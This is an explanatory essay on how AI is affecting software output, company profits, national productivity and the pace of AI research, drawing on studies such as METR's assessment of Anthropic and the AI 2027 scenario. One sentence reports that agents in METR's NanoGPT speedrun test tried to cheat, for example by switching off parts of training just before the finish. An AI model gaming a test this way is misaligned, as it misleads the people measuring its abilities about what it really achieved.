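In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. Output meant the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes, and it is merged when the changes are added to the project's main code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the result using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company had reached its target in the tenth month.

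Some of that increase might have happened without AI. To estimate AI's contribution, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these figures are too low because the methods attribute the steep company-wide rise in early 2026 to general changes over time rather than to AI. The evidence that AI raised output is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how much it did.

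Output rose gradually, by about 12% when a developer began using AI and to roughly twice its earlier level after nine months. Experience with the tools could explain this, but the models were also improving, and the researchers couldn't separate the two causes. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories (project folders) created since 2022, but by 12% in older ones, where the increase could have been due to chance. The weaker result in older repositories is in line with the slowdown METR found among developers working on mature projects.

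The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance, which suggests that engineers did not simply split their work into smaller pieces to reach the target. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. The engineers were apparently producing more code, although none of these checks measures what the code was worth.

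The cost of the tools was modest. Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, or about $19 per pull request. The company was short of people to check the work, as it produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers filled the gap, covering 84% of pull requests by the end.

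So far there is no sign that quality suffered. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. But both measures cover a short period and could miss faults that make the software harder to maintain later. The company's conditions for AI were also close to ideal, with unlimited tool budgets and a lot of new code. He and colleagues therefore consider their estimates closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

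### From code to products that people use

A merged pull request is only part of a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, through all the later stages. They distinguished three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that finish a task on their own. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

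| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (numbered versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose more as developers added newer tools: by 40% with autocomplete alone, 140% with the first kind of agent as well, and 180% with autonomous agents too. But releases rose by only 30% with all three.

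Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI now may be using it privately. A general rise in activity between the two years could inflate the results, so they checked for this by running the same test on coding tools without AI. The study covers mostly public projects and leaves out the software that companies write for their own use, a large part of the industry. A release can also contain more improvements than it used to, so a 30% rise in releases may understate the rise in useful software.

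The researchers explain the pattern with a weak-link model, in which AI's output at each stage must be combined with human effort at the next. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. This corresponds to a ρ of −3 in the two-task formula for weak links, where ten times as much of one task raised total output by only 26%. That figure is close to the 30% for releases partly by luck, since their model has more stages and doesn't weight them equally. Still, this is one of the first estimates of ρ from real production, and it indicates that people are hard to replace at the later stages.

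To find out whether anyone used the additional software, the researchers looked at Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in two of the four. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, hasn't increased in any of them, and more apps now don't gain even a small audience. The extra apps may be poor, or good ones may take longer to gain users when so many apps compete for attention, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

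Average gains across all developers are smaller still, because they include people who use AI little or not at all. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Who is using AI to code?* that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States but has raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%. AI can write a large share of code while raising output only slightly, because much of that code replaces what people would have written anyway.

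### Profits

Companies that sell AI have begun to make money from it. Anthropic earned an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, its first in the six quarters its prospectus covers. Its widely reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year is misleading because $72.4 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments as the company became more valuable.

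AI's effect on its customers' profits is harder to see. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, many more large firms were scaling agents than a year earlier, but 37% of respondents reported any effect on their organisation's earnings, slightly down from 39%. Tinkoff and colleagues observe that workers are benefiting from using AI, while their employers are still trying to capture more of that benefit and coming to terms with the cost.

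Other surveys give such different answers that no single one deserves much trust. The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* collects several of them:

- In a Deloitte survey of 3,235 senior managers, 66% reported productivity gains from AI, but only 20% reported higher revenue.
- In a PwC survey of 4,454 chief executives, 56% said they had got nothing out of their AI investments. Only 12% reported both higher revenue and lower costs.
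- In a study from the National Bureau of Economic Research, 80% of companies actively using AI reported no effect on productivity.
- Workday, a business software company, found that checking and correcting AI's output used up 37–40% of the time it was supposed to save.

Deloitte's respondents may work at firms that have invested more in AI, or may be describing teams where it worked well. Managers can also misjudge AI's effect, as the developers in METR's first trial did. Still, in each survey, managers report productivity gains more often than financial ones.

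AI can make firms more productive without raising their profits, so flat profits don't prove that it is useless to them. If every accounting firm in a city can prepare a tax return in half the time, competition may push down the price until customers receive most of the benefit. The firms' profits would hardly change, but the economy would produce more with the same labour. That gain should eventually appear in national statistics, even if it isn't visible in company accounts.

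### The AI100 panel's verdict

Every five years, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field. Its third report came out on 10 November 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, the panel wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way." It found no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or company returns, even though investment in data centres and chips had exceeded that of earlier booms.

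The evidence on AI's effect on jobs is mixed. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that by June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations where AI already does part of the work, such as programming and customer service, was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed jobs. A study by Anthropic found slower hiring of young people in these occupations but no rise in unemployment. In Denmark, researchers found no effect on earnings or hours. These results suggest that AI may already be changing whom some firms hire, but not yet the labour market as a whole.

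The panel also concluded that scaling is reaching its limits because new, high-quality data are running short and compute for the leading models costs too much. It expects developers to rely more on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. This claim about inputs is reasonable given how fast spending has grown, but it doesn't show that the scaling laws have failed. The steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss during 2026 suggests that developers can still get a good deal more out of pretraining. The panel doesn't forecast stagnation either. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports the panel's conclusion that the next five years should be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues.

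### National productivity

US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quarterly rates vary too much for one quarter to show that a boom has begun. dpa-AFX's *U.S. Labor Productivity Surges Much More Than Expected In Q3* (2026) reported a first estimate of 4.9% for the third quarter of 2025. Productivity rose 2.1% over the four quarters to September 2026.

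Productivity growth has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. AI can't explain all of this improvement, because the faster period began about three years before ChatGPT. Growth also slowed from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025, according to revised figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), even as spending on AI was rising several-fold a year. It might have slowed more without AI, but the official figures don't separate AI's contribution from everything else.

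Economist Erik Brynjolfsson claimed in February 2026 that the benefits of AI were already visible in national data, according to SmarterX's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Just Made the Overhype Argument Hard to Defend* (2026). The later figures weaken that claim but don't refute it.

AI's effect on GDP is easier to find, but most of it comes from construction. Observer's *The A.I. Boom Has a $2 Trillion Question* (2026) reports an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI-related investment added half a percentage point to US growth in 2025. A new data centre counts towards GDP when a company builds it, whether or not it later helps anyone work faster.

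Gains from using AI could be real but too small to see in official statistics, as a rough calculation shows. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, at an annual rate, equals about 0.2% of US output. Suppose all its customers were American and each dollar they spent brought them three dollars of extra output. The total gain would be about 0.65% of output, less than the fall in productivity growth between 2024 and 2025. Anthropic is one of several sellers, but a second of the same size would raise the total to only about 1.3%, spread over more than one year.

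### How large the effect could become

The economist Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, expects AI to affect the economy much less than its most impressive uses suggest. According to Delo's *Uspeh umetne inteligence še ni uspeh gospodarstva*, he reasons that savings on individual tasks don't carry over directly to the whole economy, because the overall effect depends on how much of all work AI can improve and how large the savings on that work are.

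Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of the total saving. If AI affects 5% of all work, measured by cost, and makes it 15% cheaper, total costs fall by 0.75%. Spread over ten years, that adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which nobody could detect. If AI instead affects half of all work and halves its cost, total costs fall by a quarter. The same resources can then produce a third more, which adds about 2.9 points a year and would more than double recent growth. (All these inputs are invented.)

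Pessimists and optimists can therefore agree about how AI affects programmers' work while their estimates of its effect on the economy differ thirtyfold. The gap comes mostly from different assumptions about the share of work AI will affect. Past savings are a poor guide to that share if models keep learning to do new kinds of work. But a high estimate requires large savings in hospitals, shops and building sites, for which there is much less evidence than for software. The simple multiplication also leaves out new products, which could increase the gain, and bottlenecks, which could reduce it.

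### Slow diffusion or the start of fast growth

The record so far has two main interpretations. AI may be diffusing slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Or very fast growth may have begun but not yet appear in the statistics, because it is still too small a part of the economy and perhaps also because of the J-curve.

Ordinary-looking statistics don't rule out the second interpretation. The table assumes that AI had raised the level of output by 0.1% by 2025, and shows how much AI would add to productivity growth if this contribution tripled every year or grew by half every year. Both growth rates are invented.

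| Year | Added to growth if the contribution triples yearly | Added if it grows by half yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.2 points | 0.05 points |
| 2027 | 0.6 points | 0.08 points |
| 2028 | 1.8 points | 0.11 points |

Even in the fast case, the effect in 2027 would be smaller than the change in productivity growth between 2024 and 2025, so one more year of national data may not settle the question. The earlier stages should show a difference sooner. These are rough predictions for 2027 under each interpretation:

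| Measure | If diffusion is slow | If fast growth has begun |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | Growth slows to a doubling or less | Revenue multiplies several times again |
| Software releases by developers who use AI | Still about 30% above what they would be without it | Rise towards the gain in commits |
| Use of new apps | Flat | Rises along with the number of apps |
| Share of McKinsey's respondents reporting an effect on earnings | Stays below 40% | Passes half and keeps rising |
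| US productivity growth over four quarters | Around 2% | Close to 3% by the end of the year, with gains beyond technology companies |

At present the evidence favours slow diffusion. Researchers have directly measured how much of the gain in writing code is lost before products are released, and they did so in software, where AI should face the fewest obstacles. The case for fast growth relies mostly on gains that nobody has yet measured. The main exception is revenue, since customers don't usually quadruple their spending on products that don't benefit them.

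Some evidence also suggests that the bottleneck could move. Demirer and colleagues find that agents, unlike autocomplete, already help with stages that come after writing code. The company that He and colleagues studied handed much of its reviewing to AI within months, without an obvious drop in quality. If quality holds up over several years, other firms will have good reason to do the same, and releases could begin to catch up with commits. But if hidden faults emerge, firms will have to bring back human reviewers and accept slower releases.

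## Whether automated AI research avoids these limits

Slow diffusion matters less if AI companies can automate their own research, since they don't have to wait for other organisations to change. If each model then speeds up the research behind its successor, progress could become very fast inside a few companies while hospitals, courts and most offices change slowly. Weak productivity statistics therefore can't refute a forecast of fast progress inside AI companies. A sceptic has to show that AI research is itself messy, or that faster researchers wouldn't remove its limits.

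### AI 2027 as a worked case

The AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds AI agents mainly to automate its own research. The scenario's central quantity is a multiplier for how much faster OpenBrain finds better algorithms than it would without AI.

| Date in the scenario | What the agents can do | Speed of algorithmic progress |
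|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Help with programming | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Match top engineers, with weaker judgement about what to research | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Program better than any person | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Do AI research better than any person | About 50 times |

By the end of 2027, OpenBrain has AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental work.

The scenario allows for bottlenecks. In March 2027, OpenBrain's agents can do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times normal speed, yet algorithms improve only four times as fast because programming is only part of research and the company has limited compute for experiments. The speedup rises from 4 to 50 times when the agents also become better than people at choosing which experiments to run, so the forecast depends heavily on that skill.

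In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its scenario's predictions for 2025. It estimated that measured progress had been very roughly 65% as fast as predicted, though most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the events predicted for late 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029. Test scores have since caught up with the scenario, if Naam's conversion of them into time horizons is right.

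### When the loop accelerates and when it fades

Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, but they also use up the easier discoveries. The loop accelerates only if each improvement speeds up research by more than it increases the work needed for the next one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common way to estimate which effect is larger:

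r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of inputs to AI research

If r is above 1, doubling the research effort more than doubles efficiency, so progress accelerates once AI does the research. If r is below 1, progress slows.

In this invented example, AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency doubles the research done per month, and the first doubling takes six months. The table shows how long each doubling takes if the work required per doubling grows slowly or quickly.

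| Doubling of efficiency | Each takes 1.5 times the work of the last (r = 1.7) | Each takes 3 times the work of the last (r = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 4.5 months | 9 months |
| Third | 3.4 months | 13.5 months |
| Fourth | 2.5 months | 20 months |
| Fifth | 1.9 months | 30 months |
| All five | 18 months | 6.6 years |

In both cases, efficiency rises 32-fold without any new chips. If the first loop continued at the same rate, efficiency would become infinite after 24 months. That is impossible, so r would have to fall eventually, but a great deal could happen first. The two loops are identical for the first six months, so it is hard to tell early on which one has begun.

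The example leaves out experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes the work of AI researchers and compute covers only what the company uses for research. Tadepalli (2026) explains the reasoning in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*: researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and compute is useless without ideas to test.

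With compute fixed, doubling the labour makes progress only 1.46 times as fast. This is slightly less than the 1.5-fold growth in work in the table's first loop, so each doubling would take a little longer than the last. A shortage of compute for experiments can therefore stop the acceleration even if ideas remain fairly easy to find. But better algorithms reduce the compute that many experiments need, which would offset some of the shortage.

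Another objection is that historical estimates of r may be too high, because some methods improve efficiency much more at large scale. In Davidson's invented example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If a company discovers such a method and then greatly increases its training compute, a historical estimate counts the whole fourfold gain as a result of research. During a fast feedback loop, compute would hardly grow, so the same discovery would improve the company's efficiency much less.

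Davidson accepts this argument but thinks the error is small because of how companies probably measure progress. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, the measured gain is 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company could train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold.

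Frequent measurement keeps the error small because a method discovered years ago is part of both recipes, so its growing benefit isn't counted as new progress. Even so, replacing 3.3 with 2.5 lowers r by about a quarter. The loop would still accelerate if r fell from 1.7 to 1.3, but not if it fell from 1.2 to 0.9. Davidson wants companies to publish the data needed to calculate the correction.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

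The most detailed outside evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

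The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, which METR says may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

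The result depends heavily on unreleased models. The technical report on Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model gave an earlier estimate of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz concedes that public models alone could instead support a one-time jump in ability with Claude Mythos and no change in the rate of progress. This may also explain why Epoch AI's public index has risen at a fairly steady 14 to 16 points a year.

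METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises the reasoning: new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

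A long speedup is weaker evidence of automated research than it seems, because a new training method can produce one without any automation. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought both a one-off jump in scores and a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models. METR may have seen evidence that rules out a new training method as the cause at Anthropic, but outsiders can't check it.

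Tadepalli disputes the 80% for another reason. If AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has a strong incentive to buy more research compute to match. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but research compute is separate. If AI doubled the effective labour and the company also doubled its research compute, labour would account for 55% of the resulting gain under Greenblatt's formula. Multiplying METR's 80% by this 55% gives AI a 44% share, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that the true share is below half.

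The distinction between gains from AI researchers and gains from extra compute matters for a forecast because a company can copy AI researchers cheaply, but more research compute takes chips, power and money, which grow more slowly. This holds even if one also credits AI for the extra compute, since it made the compute worth buying.

METR looked for limits on algorithms, data, training compute and experiments, and found no evidence of one that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

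### How far outsiders can trust the estimate

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions, and Anthropic plans to publish its own analysis.

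METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. According to Bot Mutiny, one team member received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

The result also went against the expectations of METR, which had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising given diminishing returns and the dependence of progress on compute. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Researchers who change their minds after seeing internal data are more persuasive than those who find what they predicted, even if nobody else can see the data.

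METR also disagreed with Anthropic about the company's safety threshold. In August 2026, Anthropic said that its models had not yet sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also found that the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

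Mowshowitz thinks METR's estimate implies that AI progress is several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. But AI 2027's multiplier covers only algorithmic progress, while METR's covers all progress in ability, including gains from more training compute. Suppose algorithms and compute each contributed half of earlier progress, compute kept growing at the same rate, and AI caused the whole acceleration. Overall progress would then double only if algorithms improved three times as fast, which AI 2027 predicted for January 2027. If overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast, algorithms are improving 1.6 times as fast, about what AI 2027 predicted for early 2026. METR's range is therefore too wide to show whether actual progress is ahead of the scenario or behind it.

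The finding also applies to one company, and Google has reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own research.

### Other measures of research automation

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that the research will plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year.

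This is a short record to extrapolate from, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The share of research that AI leads also doesn't measure how fast research goes. If the 26% were a share of working time and AI did that part instantly, research would go only 1.35 times faster unless AI also sped up the rest. The last few per cent could take much longer to automate than the first 26%.

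Employees' estimates are far higher than METR's. In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, roughly double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into their answers.

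AI can also speed up tasks more than it increases the value of the work. In METR's survey, technical workers typically said they worked three times as fast with AI, but that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. At Anthropic, each engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

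The measured gain is 12-fold in the polls, eightfold in code and about twofold in the progress of the models. These figures can all be roughly right, because in Greenblatt's formula 12 times the labour speeds up software progress 3.9 times if research compute is fixed, and software is only one source of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter test of such claims. If AI makes a company's staff four times as productive, the company should be indifferent between keeping the AI and giving it up for staff who do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. In April 2026, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

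METR has also measured what agents can do without human help. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better value only on budgets below this. The measure counts the cost of running the agent, the compute for its experiments and human working time in dollars.

METR tested six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours, which costs about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR gave the models up to $10,000 per run. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, improved speed by about 1% and 1.5%, whereas people would have improved it by about 4% for the same money.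 The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable, but most amounted to adjusting settings. The agents also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

These results probably understate what AI contributes to research now. METR didn't test the strongest models of late 2026, and it measured agents working alone, while Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. The agents also started from code that volunteers had been improving for almost two years, so the next 1% improvement may have taken people more effort than their average 1% had.

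Anthropic's models did much better on the company's own test of making training code run faster. Their speedup rose from threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The starting point may help explain this result. A large gain on code with a lot of room for improvement doesn't show that a model can improve the best existing methods.

### Judgement about what to try

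Most of the human time on the speedrun went into ideas that failed. A researcher who is better at guessing which ideas will fail can therefore save time and compute. AI 2027 relies on this skill for its jump from 4 to 50.

This skill is also hard to train. A program can measure immediately how fast code runs, but the value of a research direction may become clear only after months and an expensive training run. OpenAI's agents still fail most of their longer research tasks, and the agents in the shadow evaluations chose poor directions on the first day and stuck to them. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly assists them and can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, although they see early signs that this could change soon.

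Some evidence suggests that AI is improving quickly at less clearly defined work. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic's figure is self-reported and unaudited, and even a vague programming task usually produces a program that someone can test by running it.

A company can speed up research without automating judgement. If people choose the experiments and AI does nearly everything else, research could plausibly go two or three times as fast. But the time researchers take to make decisions would then limit the pace of research, which makes a 50-fold speed-up much harder to reach. METR's finding is good evidence for the first stage of AI 2027 but only weak evidence for the second.

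### From AI research to other fields

AI research is unusually easy to speed up, because researchers can run nearly all of it on computers and often get a clear score. METR's estimate also concerns well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the acceleration significant but says it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work. METR says its index could err in either direction. The index focuses on tasks that are easy to check, which could make it overstate progress, but it has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real effects.

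Skill at improving algorithms doesn't supply the facts that other fields lack. A medical researcher has to wait to see whether a drug harms patients after two years, however quickly an AI system designed it. A better training method also wouldn't reveal why a particular client distrusts written offers.

The best reply is that a very capable AI researcher could invent models that learn from far fewer examples, an ability LeCun says today's systems lack. Such models could pick up unwritten knowledge on the job and learn more from each experiment. That would shorten many delays, though not the two-year wait for the patients. No company has yet shown that automated research can produce such models.

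### Why forecasters' dates differ

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, reports much later dates for AGI than AI 2027 does. Part of the difference comes from forecasting different milestones. A forecaster can expect AI to take over most AI research in 2028 and still expect decades to pass before it can do nearly all other mental work.

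The table below uses invented assumptions to show how moderate disagreements add up. The second row uses the durations of the two feedback loops above.

| Assumption | Early forecast | Late forecast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does nearly all AI research | Start of 2028 | Start of 2032 | 4 years |
| Five more doublings of algorithmic efficiency | 1.5 years | 6.6 years | 5 years |
| Ability carries over to other mental work | 1 year | 10 years | 9 years |
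| AI can do nearly all mental work | 2030 | 2048 | 18 years |

Half of the gap comes from the third assumption, about which a study of research inside an AI company provides the least evidence. METR's result mainly supports an earlier date in the first row. It doesn't settle the second row, because the published figures don't show whether the next improvements will be easier or harder to find than the last ones.
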